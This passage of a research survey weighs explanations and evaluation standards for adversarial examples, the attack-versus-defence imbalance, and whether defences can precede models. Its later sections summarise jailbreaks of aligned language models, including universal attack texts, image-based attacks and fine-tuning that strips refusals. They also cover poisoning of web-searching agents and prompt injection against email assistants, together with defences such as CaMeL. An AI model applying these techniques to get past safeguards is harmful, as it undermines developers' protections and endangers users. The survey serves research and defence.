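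*Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to that of Ilyas and colleagues. It argues that adversarial training makes a network abandon fragile features, so the network has fewer features to represent and needs less superposition. In a test on artificial data, the network dropped exactly the features that the researchers had chosen in advance to be fragile. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) adds that correlations in the data constrain how features overlap, which could explain why the same attack works on different networks. It presents interference as a complement to earlier explanations.

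Salvatore and colleagues offer a geometric explanation. They consider all the images that a network assigns to a class, such as "cat", with more than 90% confidence, and ask in how many directions these images vary. Their main measure uses the variance λ of the images along each independent direction:

dimension = (sum of all λ)² / (sum of all λ²)

If the images vary equally in 10 directions and not at all in any other, the dimension is 10. For the images that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network assigns to a class, the measured dimension was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For real photographs of a class, it was about 10. A network's "cat" region therefore fills so much of the space of possible images that a photograph of anything else is likely to lie close to it.

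They predicted that more robust networks would have regions of lower dimension, and found this pattern across 18 networks. Even the most robust network's regions had a dimension of about 250. Almost all the random samples they examined from the regions looked like noise, but a few from the most robust networks were recognisable as a horse, a dog or a deer. In CLIP, a model that matches images to text, the region for a string of gibberish had about as high a dimension as the region for "a photo of a bedroom".

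Some of the pattern may come from how Salvatore and colleagues sample the regions. They start from random noise and adjust it only until the network is confident enough. If small changes can fool a network, the samples stay close to the noise and vary in almost as many directions as noise does. A high dimension could then be another symptom of vulnerability rather than its cause. Settling this would require changing the dimension directly and measuring whether robustness changes too.

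These explanations may be partly compatible, since fragile features could also be the ones that interfere most. But they give different causes, and an experiment that supports one does not rule out the others. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also leave open whether the effect of image size comes mainly from the geometry of the data or from the design of the networks.

### What counts as understanding

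Understanding is a vague goal that a researcher could use to excuse almost any result. To limit this, Rando and colleagues propose that each paper state whether it is for security or for scientific understanding, and that readers judge it by that stated purpose.

Rando and colleagues apply different standards to papers about security and papers about understanding. For a security paper, they accept a loosely defined problem if the possible harm is clear and immediate. For example, it is useful to know that people can make a language model produce harmful text, even if nobody can measure "harmful" precisely. For a paper about understanding, they recommend formal, well-defined problems, such as attacks with a fixed limit on the change to each pixel, because researchers can then measure progress and compare methods. Such a paper does not need a realistic attacker, but possible harm does not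 justify a vague problem.

The rule would also affect how researchers present their work. A reader of Olsson's post said that many papers introduce new kinds of adversarial example without an open research problem as motivation. The reader wondered whether the researchers saw the work as a research problem but described a real-world threat because they thought reviewers expected one. Under the rule, such a paper would fail as security research if its threat was unrealistic, even if the same experiments would make a good scientific paper.

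Carlini set a different standard in a 2021 talk. In his slides for *Adversarial attacks that matter*, he wrote "I don't care if a defense is robust"; he cared that "we learn something new". A broken defence can meet this standard if the way it breaks is new. The defence that was broken by a one-character change did poorly by this standard. Its inventors had offered an explanation for why attacks raised its accuracy, but the real reason was that the attack ran in the wrong direction.

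In 2021, Carlini thought that researchers would learn most from real systems, such as content filters, malware scanners and ad blockers, where an attacker may not know the model's design or how it processes its inputs. He suggested looking for assumptions that hold in practice but few people have studied. Five years later, in a paper he co-wrote with Rando, he recommended narrow, formal problems to anyone seeking scientific understanding. The two recommendations suit different stages of research. Studying a real system can reveal that a common assumption is wrong, and a formal problem then makes it easier to work out what follows from a better one.

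Neither standard includes a way to recognise something new, but the work on fragile features suggests asking whether an experiment could have contradicted the explanation. A network trained on the relabelled photographs could have scored 10%, which would have been strong evidence against the explanation by Ilyas and colleagues. The later explanations can be tested in similar ways. If someone removed superposition from a large network and it stayed just as vulnerable, that would be strong evidence against Gorton and Lewis's account. A highly robust network whose regions had a dimension near 3,060 would likewise be strong evidence against the account of Salvatore and colleagues.

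A wrong explanation can pass this test, because researchers learn something by finding evidence against it. Goodfellow and colleagues' proposal that networks are vulnerable because they are nearly linear was specific enough for others to check. In addition to the evidence against it described earlier, Ilyas and colleagues cite findings that less linear classifiers are no more robust.

By the same test, a paper that uses a known method to fool one more undefended image classifier cannot be justified as adding to understanding. Szegedy and colleagues had already shown that such failures exist, and any informed reader would now expect the attack to work. Testing a new defence only against weak attacks is no more informative, because readers cannot tell whether the defence works or the attacks were poor.

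It is harder to tell when a whole line of research has failed, because there is no set date by which it should have produced understanding. Olsson expected some approaches to adversarial examples to yield valuable insights in the long run and others to be dead ends, but she did not say in her post which were which. One sign of success would be an explanation that led to a better defence. Salvatore and colleagues hope that theirs will inspire one. Gorton and Lewis's explanation is less encouraging. If superposition is the main cause of adversarial examples, a network can become robust only by giving up some of the capacity that superposition provides.

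## The view that much of the work serves neither purpose

A defence that withstands changes of up to 0.02 per pixel may not protect any product, because no real attacker has to respect that limit. It may also add nothing to scientific understanding if its inventors only wanted to beat the previous defence's score. Several researchers think much of the published work has both faults. Some blame researchers' choice of problems, and others blame what conferences reward.

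### Defences against unspecified attackers

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) argued that papers on defences had mostly studied "abstract, toy games that do not relate to any specific security concern". Five researchers from Google Brain and Princeton wrote it, including Ian Goodfellow, the first author of the 2014 paper on the fast gradient sign method.

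Their criticism covers papers that give security as their motive but let the attacker make only a small change to an input the model already classifies correctly. They exempt studies with other motives, such as imitating biology, and some of the existing work on spam, malware and network intrusion.

Well over fifty recent papers used nearly the same rules, in which the attacker receives a randomly chosen input, may alter it up to a fixed limit, and wins if the model gets it wrong. Gilmer and colleagues knew of no applied work that had used these rules to secure a real system. They ask anyone who makes a security claim to describe at least one plausible attack that fits the study's rules.

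### What attackers want and what limits them

To find rules that fit real attacks, Gilmer and colleagues classified attackers by their goals, their knowledge, the order in which attacker and defender move, and the inputs an attacker may submit. A banned visitor trying to get past a face scanner can succeed with any wrong identification, but someone impersonating a particular employee needs a specific one. An attacker's knowledge may range from full access to the model's internals (white-box access) to what can be learned from a limited number of queries.

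The side that moves second has an advantage. A defender who moves second can collect the attacker's inputs and train on them, while one who moves first has to withstand attacks that nobody has seen yet. Papers on small changes to inputs generally assume that the defender moves first, whereas spammers and filter makers take turns indefinitely.

Gilmer and colleagues distinguish five levels of freedom in what the attacker may submit, and looked for a realistic setting for each.

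| What the attacker may submit | A setting that fits |
|---|---|
| A given input, with a change that people cannot detect | None found |
| A given input, with any change that preserves its content | Illegally streaming a pay-per-view match |
| Any input that looks genuine to a person | Getting past a face scanner while guards watch |
| Any input that carries a required payload | Sending spam or malware |
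| Any input at all | Unlocking a stolen phone that uses face recognition |

In the streaming example, someone streams a boxing match to people who have not paid for it. An automated system compares streams with the copyrighted broadcast and may shut down any that match. The attacker has to change the video so that the system misses the match, while keeping the fight watchable. The change can be large and obvious, because the viewers also want the stream to stay up and will accept a cropped picture, a wide border or a recording of a television screen. Gilmer and colleagues report that people already do this.

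A guarantee for changes of up to 0.02 per pixel would not stop any of them. Even moving the picture sideways by one pixel, which viewers would hardly notice, can turn a pixel at a sharp edge from black to white, a change 50 times the limit.

Gilmer and colleagues could not find a real product whose attackers had to keep their changes undetectable. Subtlety can help an attacker, for example by delaying discovery, but an obvious change may still succeed.

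The altered stop sign does not fit the usual rules either. Someone who wants self-driving cars to miss the sign can put a bag over it or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works from every angle and in any light. Designers have to prepare for missing signs anyway, because wind can blow them over. A driver who wants to avoid traffic fines gains little from a number plate that fools only the software, because a person may review the photograph. A spray that overexposes the photograph would stop both the software and the reviewer from reading the plate.

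Gilmer and colleagues also tested whether a defence that did well under the usual rules could withstand other changes to the image. They chose the leading defence for handwritten digits, which other researchers had failed to break when no pixel could change by more than 0.3 of the brightness range. When they changed the background by any amount but left the digit and a two-pixel margin around it alone, robust accuracy fell to zero. A simpler attack, which drew a line across the image at a random angle, needed a median of only six queries to cause an error.

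An attacker who needs only some error, on any input, can submit unaltered inputs until the model gets one wrong. Many defences make this easier because they raise the error rate on unaltered inputs. Of the CIFAR-10 networks described earlier, the ordinary one was right on 95.3% of photographs, so an attacker would need 48 random photographs for a 90% chance of at least one error. The adversarially trained network was right on 90.8%, so the attacker would need 24.

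Goodfellow disagreed with his co-authors about this, and the paper includes his view separately. He argued that it matters for security whether an attacker can find errors easily, repeat them reliably and use them against many models. The fast gradient sign method causes an error in one step on most undefended models, whereas someone who submits random photographs has to keep trying until one happens to cause an error. He thought the right balance between accuracy and robustness depended on how often attackers would be present. In an example from his own work, one defended model was better than an undefended one only if attackers were present at least 7.1% of the time.

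### Simplified problems as a first step

Goodfellow and his co-authors intended the fixed limit on each change in 2014 as a toy problem that would be easy to evaluate, and hoped that its solution would carry over to other problems. Its exact rules made it easy for others to build on, which is one reason so many papers followed. Goodfellow added in 2018 that research on small changes could reveal how deep networks work, which could later help improve security.

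This is a good reason to start with a simplified problem, but this one proved harder to evaluate than intended. Researchers could only estimate robust accuracy, and later work found that 18 proposed defences were weaker than first reported. By 2018 the best defences were trained directly on the limit used in the test, and they did not seem to work under other threat models.

Gilmer and colleagues ask researchers either to study a realistic attacker or to give a more specific reason for studying small changes, probably one other than security. As an example of realistic work, they cite Sculley, Wachman and Brodley, who found that spammers were misspelling words that filters associated with spam, and designed a filter to handle the misspellings. The filter could still make mistakes, but it addressed a tactic spammers were using at the time.

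They also suggest testing defences against obvious changes by collecting several kinds of change that preserve an image's content, training the model on some, and testing it on the rest. This would give a rough idea of how well the model handles changes its designers did not foresee, although a determined attacker could still find worse ones.

### What 88 security papers studied

Apruzzese and colleagues share the aims of Gilmer and colleagues, but note that the earlier paper was mostly about vision and deep learning and covered only work from before 2018. They reviewed all 88 papers on attacks against machine learning, or on defences, that four leading security conferences published from 2019 to 2021.

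| What the papers did | Share of the 88 |
|---|---|
| Tested only neural networks | 89% |
| Ran experiments on benchmarks | 80% |
| Used image data | 63% |
| Experimented on real systems | 20% |
| Considered malware, phishing or network intrusion | 5% |

Benchmarks, the standard datasets researchers use to compare results, usually test a model on its own rather than as part of a deployed system. Malware scanners and phishing detectors face determined attackers, yet only four or five of the 88 papers tested systems like these. Companies also use many models other than neural networks, partly because they have years of records stored in tables.

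Apruzzese and colleagues do not think any individual paper is wrong. They consider it legitimate to test one neural network on images, but when most researchers do this, the field learns little about other systems. Their own sample leaves out machine learning conferences and ends in 2021, before much of the work on language models.

The review also found some attacks that did not depend on fooling the model. One exploits how a system shrinks images before classifying them. The model correctly labels the shrunken image, but that image shows something different from the original. Another uses flat images of people to make real self-driving cars stop. Apruzzese and colleagues count stopping as the correct response because the cars' designers chose to prioritize human shapes. Testing only the model's accuracy would not reveal either attack.

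Apruzzese and colleagues make four recommendations. The first is that a threat model should state precisely what the attacker knows about every component of the system, and what the attacker can do to it. Even the term "white-box" had different meanings in the papers they reviewed. A white-box attacker had the training data in some papers but not in others, and in one paper an attacker who knew almost everything except the training data was "gray-box".

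They also want threat models to include the costs to both attacker and defender. A designer would first use the attacker's costs and benefits to estimate how likely an attack is. The designer would then combine that likelihood with the damage the attack would do to estimate the risk, and compare the risk with the cost of a countermeasure. In the review, 57% of papers tried to measure the cost of an attack or defence, but they often left out people's time and expertise.

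Another recommendation is that companies and academics should collaborate more, for example through rewards for reporting flaws or through outline diagrams of a company's system. The last is that researchers should publish their code, which only 51% of the papers did, and that the field should learn from mistakes in it. After the developers of DeepSec, a platform for evaluating attacks and defences, released their code, other researchers used it to find flaws in the evaluation.

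Apruzzese and colleagues add that a paper can be a valid contribution without following any of these recommendations. They also think researchers can legitimately study attackers with perfect knowledge, even though companies will usually prioritize more common threats.

### Changing the system instead of the model

In *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*, Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue that most companies should keep an ordinary model, which is more accurate than a robust one, and manage the risk of attack by changing the system around it.

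They start by comparing errors. A robust model usually makes more mistakes on ordinary inputs, and makes up for them only on inputs that someone attacks. Let A be the accuracy of the ordinary model, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of inputs that are attacks. Raff and colleagues assume that every attack fools the ordinary model and that no attack adds to the robust model's usual error rate. If all errors cost the same, the robust model is better only when

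z < p × A

Suppose the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of inputs are attacks. Then z must be less than 0.95 percentage points, so the robust model has to be more than 94.05% accurate.

Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 cost far more than that. It lowered accuracy on ordinary photographs by 4.5 points and raised accuracy on attacked ones from zero to 70.9%. The loss and the gain balance when

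4.5 × (1 − p) = 70.9 × p

which gives p ≈ 6%, close to the 7.1% in Goodfellow's example. If fewer than 6% of inputs are attacks, adversarial training causes more errors than it prevents.

The threshold is much lower if a successful attack does more damage than an ordinary mistake. In an example from Raff and colleagues, an honest borrower who receives a loan by mistake may pay it back, but a fraudster may have moved the money abroad. If a successful attack did 100 times as much damage as an ordinary error, adversarial training in the CIFAR-10 example would be worthwhile once about one input in 1,600 was an attack. This leaves out the computation needed for training, which is also in dispute. Raff and colleagues say that a robust model can easily take 100 to over 1,000 times the usual computation, whereas Carlini's 2019 slides gave 10 to 50 times.

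A company can instead try to reduce p. It can require a payment card or a security key before anyone gets a prediction, add hand-written rules around the model, or retrain every few months so that old attacks stop working. To make poisoning harder, it can attach a cryptographic signature to each training example and its label, which reveals any later tampering.

Raff and colleagues also recommend checking random predictions by hand, which helps a company estimate p. If the company checks 49 predictions and finds no attack, it can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than 6% of inputs. Showing that they make up less than one in 1,600 takes about 4,800 checks. Both figures assume that the checkers can recognise an attack.

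In one of the eight cases Raff and colleagues discuss, fraudsters used stolen photographs and faked video to pass a face check at a Chinese government tax office, and obtained $77 million with false invoices. The researchers would have had the office register people in person and give each of them a cryptographic key. An antivirus product from Cylance was harder to protect because anyone could buy it and study it at home. Outsiders worked out which pieces of text its list of safe programs relied on, and inserted them into malicious files. The researchers think a robust model was one of the few workable remedies in that case.

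The argument depends heavily on the values of p, which Raff and colleagues mostly set by judgment. They put the probability of poisoning near zero because poisoning often fails in careful tests and because companies can check where their data comes from. A company that trains a language model on much of the internet cannot easily check this. Signing the data would not help either if an attacker had published the harmful text before the company collected it.

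Raff and colleagues object to most companies paying for a robust model now, but they make exceptions for governments, banks and companies whose models become part of other companies' products. They expect attacks on models to become more attractive as companies close off easier routes, so they advise companies to plan for robust models in the long term. They would still support research on attacks and defences even if no real attack ever happened, because it helps explain what models learn and why.

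### Why attacks outnumber defences

Organisations that need a robust model depend on researchers for usable defences. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (Zhang, 2026) argues that the field rewards finding weaknesses more than fixing them.

Zhang labelled the papers cited by 16 reviews of AI security and privacy as attack or defence, according to each paper's main contribution. Removing duplicates left 644 attack papers and 518 defence papers. Security venues had 189 attack papers and 90 defence papers, a ratio of 2.10, while AI venues had 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. NeurIPS and ICML, two leading machine learning conferences, had more defence papers than attack papers, but the vision conference CVPR had 4.64 attack papers for every defence paper.

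The review by Apruzzese and colleagues supports the finding for security conferences. They counted papers instead of relying on citations, and only 24 of the 88 papers they reviewed considered defences.

Zhang's ratio of attack papers to defence papers depends on the choice of reviews. One review, on black-box attacks, cites 172 attack papers and 5 defence papers. Another, on certified robustness, cites 19 attack papers and 162 defence papers. The ratio for all 16 reviews, counting duplicates, is 1.40. It falls to 1.10 without the review of black-box attacks and rises to 1.92 without the one on certified robustness. Zhang acknowledges that citations in reviews reflect how their authors present the field, and that recent papers are underrepresented because reviews take time to write.

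One of several reasons Zhang gives for the imbalance is that novelty is easier to achieve with an attack. Researchers can publish an attack that applies a known technique to a new target, so each new language model is an opportunity for more papers. Researchers who propose a defence, by contrast, have to show that it survives attackers who adapt to it.

Reviewers also expect different evidence for attacks and defences. One success on one model, under favourable conditions, is enough to show that an attack is possible. For example, some attacks reconstruct private training data from the updates that computers exchange when they train a model together. These attacks are often strongest when each update is based on a single training example. Reviewers expect a defence to work on many models and data sets, against many attackers, without making the model much less useful.

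Defences can also cost more to build than attacks. With fairly accessible laboratory equipment, researchers can work out the contents of a neural network from physical signals emitted by the device that runs it. To prevent this, a company may have to redesign its hardware.

These reasons are plausible, though the citation counts do not test them. Acceptance rates for attack and defence papers of similar quality would be more direct evidence, but Zhang does not have those rates.

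The number of papers is also a poor measure of protection. Gilmer and colleagues were criticising a field that already had plenty of defence papers, and more of the same kind would not have satisfied them. The review of certified robustness alone cites 162 defence papers, yet Zhang notes that methods with meaningful guarantees for small models often do not extend well to larger ones. A count of papers also omits the defences that companies keep private and the repairs they make to their products because of attack papers.

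Zhang considers the objection that a young field may need more attack papers because researchers have to know how systems fail before they can protect them. Zhang accepts this for some areas, but replies that researchers have studied others, including adversarial examples, for years. Zhang adds that the gap between attack and defence papers widened as the field grew, when it should have narrowed. This is weak evidence, because the gap is a difference in the number of papers per year. If a field grows from 12 attack papers and 10 defence papers to 120 and 100, the gap widens from 2 to 20 but the ratio stays the same.

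Another objection is that companies mainly need help deploying existing defences. Zhang agrees that this may be true in some areas, and would extend the support to engineering and deployment. But if defences exist only inside companies, other researchers cannot check or build on them.

### The same imbalance in research on web-searching agents

Deep-research agents are language-model systems that search the web, read many pages and write a report with citations. *Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reviews 34 studies of the security of these agents and of related search systems. Of these, 18 mainly contribute attacks, only five propose defences, and the other 11 are benchmarks and measurement studies. Only 11 of the 34 ran their tests on the real web, and 19 used simulated or offline collections of pages.

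The area is new, since 29 of the 34 studies first appeared in 2025 or later, so the argument for finding weaknesses first applies better here than to image classifiers. Researchers also have good reasons to use a simulated web. False pages on the real web could mislead people outside the experiment, and in a simulation researchers can decide the right answer in advance, as Luo and colleagues did in their experiment with invented products. Still, none of the studies ran a complete poisoning attack on a commercial deep-research product, so this work doesn't show how well those products would resist one.

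The studies also neglect some threats that may be serious. About two thirds assume an attacker who publishes new web pages, and only three consider an attacker who edits existing ones. In one of those three, researchers rewrote about 13 words on one page that agents often retrieved, and 38% to 51% of the agents' reports then cited that page. Only one study covers attacks that run up the user's costs, and it ranked them as the highest risk of the attacks it tested.

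Only 14 of the 34 studies test any defence. Almost none of those 14 use adaptive attacks, which Carlini and others had recommended in their 2019 guide.

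## The argument that defences appear only after a model exists

Zhang's call for more defence research assumes that researchers can build useful defences before they know which models will need them. A sceptic could object in four steps:

1. Researchers fit each defence to a particular model and task.
2. Each new model brings weaknesses that earlier defences did not cover.
3. The attacker acts after the defender has committed to a design.
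4. Useful defences therefore appear only after a model exists, and research done earlier is idle.

No single author seems to have made the whole argument, though several have made parts of it. Zhang comes closest, in replying to people who think that defences may be "premature, weak, or misleading" if they are built before researchers understand the threats. Their view concerns whether the threats are understood rather than whether a model exists yet.

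*Position: Towards Resilience Against Adversarial Examples* (Dai, Xiang and colleagues, 2024) gives evidence that defences are narrow. In a test covering many kinds of attack, including some the defenders had not foreseen, the best defence had a robust accuracy of only 3.3% against the most harmful attack.

However, Dai and colleagues distinguish a defence algorithm from the defended model it produces. Adversarial training is a defence algorithm that anyone can apply to a new model, even though each defended model is specific to one task. The designer must decide in advance which attacks to train against.

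Zhang says that each newly deployed model or interface gives attackers something else to attack. Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) give an example in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* They studied aligned models, which developers have trained to be helpful and to avoid harmful output. The text attacks available at the time made one such model, Vicuna, produce abusive language in at most 8% of trials. They also attacked four systems that accept pictures as well as text, at least two of them built around Vicuna, and altered pictures succeeded every time. Adding picture input had opened a new route to the language model, although the weakness itself was already a decade old.

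The best supported step in this argument is that the attacker has the advantage of moving second, as described earlier. *Data Poisoning Won't Save You From Facial Recognition* (Radiya-Dixit, Hong and colleagues, 2021) also notes that evasion favours the attacker for this reason. In his interview with Cognitive Revolution, Carlini said that published defences are also so easily broken because people who have spent six months building a defence want it to work, and find it hard to switch to trying to break it. He thought this might be half of the explanation.

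### Lag, testing and usefulness

The sceptic argues that early research is pointless because defences appear only after a model exists and nobody can test a defence without one.

The historical claim that defences lag seems broadly right. Zhang finds that in areas organised around one kind of attack, defences tend to come later and in reaction to attacks. Makers of spam filters likewise began reading the text inside images only after spammers had put it there. But these defences lagged behind attacks, whereas the argument is about lagging behind models. Counts of attack and defence papers cannot measure either delay. Measuring them would require the dates of each model, the first attack on it and the first defence that worked.

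The claim about testing is methodological. Robust accuracy is a property of a particular model, and even the one-line proof for the linear classifier used that classifier's weights. But researchers can learn something from a model similar to the one they care about. The public could not yet use the picture features of GPT-4 or Google's Gemini when Carlini, Nasr and colleagues ran their picture attacks, so they tested smaller open models of a similar kind. Developers can learn from such a test what to check before release, although it cannot establish how well the commercial product will resist attacks.

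Neither claim implies that early research is useless. Even if defences always appear after a model exists, they could appear sooner or work better because of what researchers learned from older models. To dismiss early research, the sceptic must also assume that little of this knowledge applies to new models. Language models are a good test of that assumption, because researchers had studied adversarial examples for a decade before these models came into wide use.

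### The 2023 conjecture about language models

Text attacks on Vicuna had a low success rate, which could have meant either that its training had made it robust or that the attacks were weak. To find out which, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues tested attacks on GPT-2, an older and easier target, using cases where an exhaustive search had already found a text that worked. The better of two published attacks solved only 11% of these cases, and 31% when it could use ten times as much text. Because these attacks missed so many known solutions, their failure against a model cannot show that the model is robust.

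In June 2023 they therefore conjectured that an improved text attack might make aligned language models produce harmful output. A month later, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) reported such an attack. It got Vicuna to comply with 99 of 100 harmful requests. On a stricter measure, requiring the model to produce a particular harmful text, it succeeded 88% of the time, compared with 25% for the best earlier method tested.

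Zou and colleagues found that attack texts developed on small open models also worked on commercial models that they could only query. The success rate was up to 84% on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Anthropic's Claude. They suggest that the OpenAI models were more vulnerable because Vicuna, one of the open models, was trained on ChatGPT's outputs. The results are evidence that different models can share weaknesses, although the figure for Claude suggests that models can also differ a great deal.

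The conjecture was a weak forecast, since only a month passed and Nicholas Carlini and Milad Nasr worked on both papers. The ideas the two teams used are better evidence that older research carried over. The warning that a failed attack proves little came from years of broken image defences. Zou and colleagues say that the main elements of their attack had already appeared in very similar forms, and that combining them carefully made it reliable.

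No comparable defence carried over. Zou and colleagues pointed out that people almost never use the best defences for image models, because of the drawbacks and narrow scope described earlier. They saw the history of image models as a reason to look for alternatives to repairing a model after training. Carlini and colleagues' 2023 paper had left open whether older insights about attack and defence would transfer to language models. Within a month there was a good answer for attacks, but not for defences.

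Experience with image classifiers would probably also have been a poor guide to which attacks work best on language models. In early 2025, Carlini told Cognitive Revolution that people typing prompts could often get past defences that defeated mathematical attacks. He found this strange, because a language model is still a mathematical object whose gradients an attacker can compute, and he had no explanation for it.

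### Models meant to resist fine-tuning

A developer who publishes a model's weights cannot rely on its training to make it refuse harmful requests. Anyone with the weights can remove the refusals by fine-tuning the model, or training it a little further. RepNoise and TAR are two defences designed to make models resist this.

Carlini advised students who attacked such models and showed that people could still fine-tune them. He told Cognitive Revolution that the defences repeated mistakes he knew from image classifiers. One paper argued that its model was safe because its gradients were difficult to use, which he called "literally the exact same argument" that people had made for image defences in 2017. TAR used a form of adversarial training, but only against weak, single-step attacks. Early work on images had already shown that stronger attacks defeat models trained this way. When Carlini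 read the TAR paper, he assumed that the defence would fail.

Carlini also said that many of the techniques were very different, and that the students had to work hard to make their attacks succeed. They knew from the old lessons which parts of the defences to suspect, but they needed the actual models to test those suspicions. This is Carlini's recollection of a successful attack, and it would be stronger evidence if he had published his prediction beforehand.

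The surviving lessons from these two cases are largely about how defences fail, and a sceptic could object to that even after accepting this account. But such lessons are useful to defenders too. TAR could have used stronger attacks in training from the start, although nobody knows whether the resulting defence would have held. At the least, a developer who knew the history would have had a reason not to publish weights based on the original claim.

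### Photographs that must fool later models

The example that best supports the sceptic is Fawkes, a tool that people had downloaded 500,000 times by April 2021. People use it to make small changes to their photographs before posting them online. If a company collects these photographs and uses them in a face-recognition system, the system should link the person's name to misleading features and fail to recognise them in an unaltered photograph, such as one from a security camera. A similar tool, LowKey, appeared in January 2021.

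Altering photographs in this way is technically a poisoning attack on the company's system, but the poisoner is the one seeking protection. This reverses the usual order of moves. The person has to commit first, because they can't alter a photograph again once a company has copied it, and the company can choose its model later.

Radiya-Dixit and colleagues tested the tools on more than 50,000 photographs of 530 celebrities. WebFace, an ordinary recognition model, failed to identify protected people 55% to 77% of the time, compared with 8% for everyone else. Acting as the company would, the researchers then ran public photographs through the tools and trained the model to treat the altered and original versions of a face alike. After that, it recognised people who had used the tools as reliably as it recognised anyone else. A separate detector identified altered photographs with 99.8% precision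 and recall.

A company could also wait for a better model. The researchers tested this with models whose developers had not considered the tools. The newest were MagFace, published in March 2021, and OpenAI's CLIP, published that January, which the researchers adapted to recognise faces.

| Tool | Released | Models it misled | Models that resisted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fawkes 0.3 | July 2020 | WebFace, which it was designed to fool | All the others |
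| LowKey | January 2021 | Older models and MagFace | Adapted CLIP |
| Fawkes 1.0 | April 2021 | Older models | MagFace and adapted CLIP |

Updating Fawkes did not protect people who had already used the old version. The new version alone fooled the model every time, but when half of a person's photographs carried the old changes and half the new ones, the model made errors only 6% of the time. The company needs only some usable photographs, and most people already had unaltered ones online before the tools existed.

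The dates complicate the claim that the tools stopped working because newer models appeared. CLIP appeared in the same month as LowKey, and both CLIP and MagFace were public before Fawkes 1.0. Those failures show that the protection did not transfer to some models that already existed. LowKey still misled MagFace, though, which came out two months later. A separate experiment with general image classifiers is better evidence about the effect of time. Images altered to fool a group of models from 2015 also fooled other models of that period but had almost no effect on later ones.

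Protection that has to last for years can fail even if each new model is unlikely to defeat it. Suppose a set of altered photographs has an independent 90% chance of withstanding each new recognition model. A company that tries ten models needs only one to work, so the chance that the protection holds is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%.

The tests used tidy collections of photographs with one protected person at a time, which may have made the company's task easier. The researchers also knew of no commercial face-recognition system built on CLIP. But they expect protection tools to fail whatever model the company uses, mainly because the company can keep trying after the person can no longer revise the protection. They therefore recommend restricting face recognition by law rather than building better tools.

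This supports the sceptic's view that a fixed defence can fail against a model that does not exist yet, but it doesn't justify waiting for the model, because people who wait will already have posted their photographs unprotected. The research was useful because it came early enough to give people a reason not to post photographs they would otherwise have shared.

### Models that keep changing

If defenders lose because they commit to a design first, one answer is to keep changing the design. Developers usually train a model, freeze its parameters and use it indefinitely, so an attacker who finds one mistake can exploit it repeatedly. Goodfellow (2019), in *A Research Agenda*, proposed models that change each time they run.

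Goodfellow considers an image classifier that is wrong on 2% of ordinary inputs, and an attacker who may submit 10,000. Finding an ordinary image that causes an error takes 50 attempts on average, and the attacker then resubmits that image every time. For an ordinary error rate r and m submissions, the error rate under attack is about

(m − 1/r) / m

Here that is (10,000 − 50) / 10,000, or 99.5%. For it to be 5%, the classifier could be wrong on only about one ordinary input in 9,500.

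Adding randomness helps only a little. If a model picks its answer at random but is wrong 60% of the time on some input, an attacker who keeps submitting that input succeeds 60% of the time. Goodfellow concluded that the model itself has to keep changing, so that an input that fools it today may not fool it tomorrow. His article includes a simple defence of this kind, which he offered as a direction for research and not as a real-world security measure.

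The value of such a defence depends on whether attackers can practise against it. At a guarded gate with a face scanner, someone who keeps returning in different disguises risks arrest, so a fixed model with a low error rate may be enough. That changes if the attacker can buy a copy of the scanner to practise on. A detector of faked images is easier to attack, because someone can upload many fakes from anonymous accounts, see which one passes, and spread it with the added credibility of having passed.

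The main difficulty is that updates can damage a model. Goodfellow admitted that developers have good reason to freeze models, because they can test a frozen model thoroughly but cannot yet verify that a training method will keep producing reliable updates.

Dai and colleagues propose updating a defence when new attacks appear rather than changing it constantly. They call a defence resilient if it resists known attacks well, partly resists new ones, recovers quickly and stays accurate on ordinary inputs throughout. The defender accepts an error rate of δₖ on known attacks and a higher rate, δᵤ, on new ones. After a new attack appears, the defender has time Δt to reduce the error rate on it to δₖ. A photo-sharing site might, for example, accept 10% errors on known attacks and 40% on a new one, as long as it cuts errors on the new one to 10% within two days.

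A defender who updates a model after an attack sees the altered input but not the original or the correct label, and may have only a few examples to train on. Training the model on a new attack may also weaken its resistance to an old one. And if the defender trains it on whatever people submit, attackers can poison the updates, as in the SpamBayes attack.

Dai and colleagues suggest starting with an easier version of the problem, which they call continual adaptive robustness. Here the defender learns what form a new attack takes, perhaps because a research group publishes it or the company's own security team finds it. The defender can then apply the attack to clean, correctly labelled training data, which removes the problems of missing labels and poisoned updates. In 2024 the researchers knew of no work that directly addressed even this version.

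Under this proposal, the final defence still comes after the model and the attack, but researchers can prepare in advance the procedure for updating it. They can test that procedure on today's models by introducing attacks one at a time and measuring how much time and data each recovery takes. Published attacks are useful here because they let the defender start updating before an attacker finds the same weakness.

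### Rules outside the model

A defence can also be independent of the model if it restricts what the surrounding system may do. An example is Carlini's rule, described earlier, that an assistant may not type into password boxes. The rule's designer does not need to know which model the assistant will use or which prompt might mislead it.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025) applies this approach to prompt injection. In its system, CaMeL, one language model turns the user's request into a short program without seeing any emails or web pages. Another model reads that untrusted material but cannot take actions. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from, and checks each action against a set of rules before carrying it out. If a user asks for a summary of an email, an instruction hidden in the email cannot add a step that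 forwards the inbox to a stranger.

The protection comes from the separation and the rules, so a developer could replace either language model without redesigning the defence. This is a counterexample to the premise that every defence has to fit a particular model. Developers can write and check much of such a system before they choose its models.

This type of design assumes that the user's request is honest, so it does not stop a user who wants harmful text. An email can still mislead the model that reads it into writing a false summary, because that requires no forbidden action. Someone also has to write the rules. Loose rules can permit harmful actions, while overly strict ones require approval for so many steps that the user approves them out of habit. A plan made in advance is also awkward when the right next step depends on what the email says.

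The design does not suit every task either. An assistant's developer can list actions that need permission, such as sending money or sharing a file, but there is no equivalent list for a spam filter, which only judges the content of messages. For spam filters, malware scanners and face recognition, the model's own robustness still matters, and the sceptic's argument is stronger.

### When a defender can afford to wait

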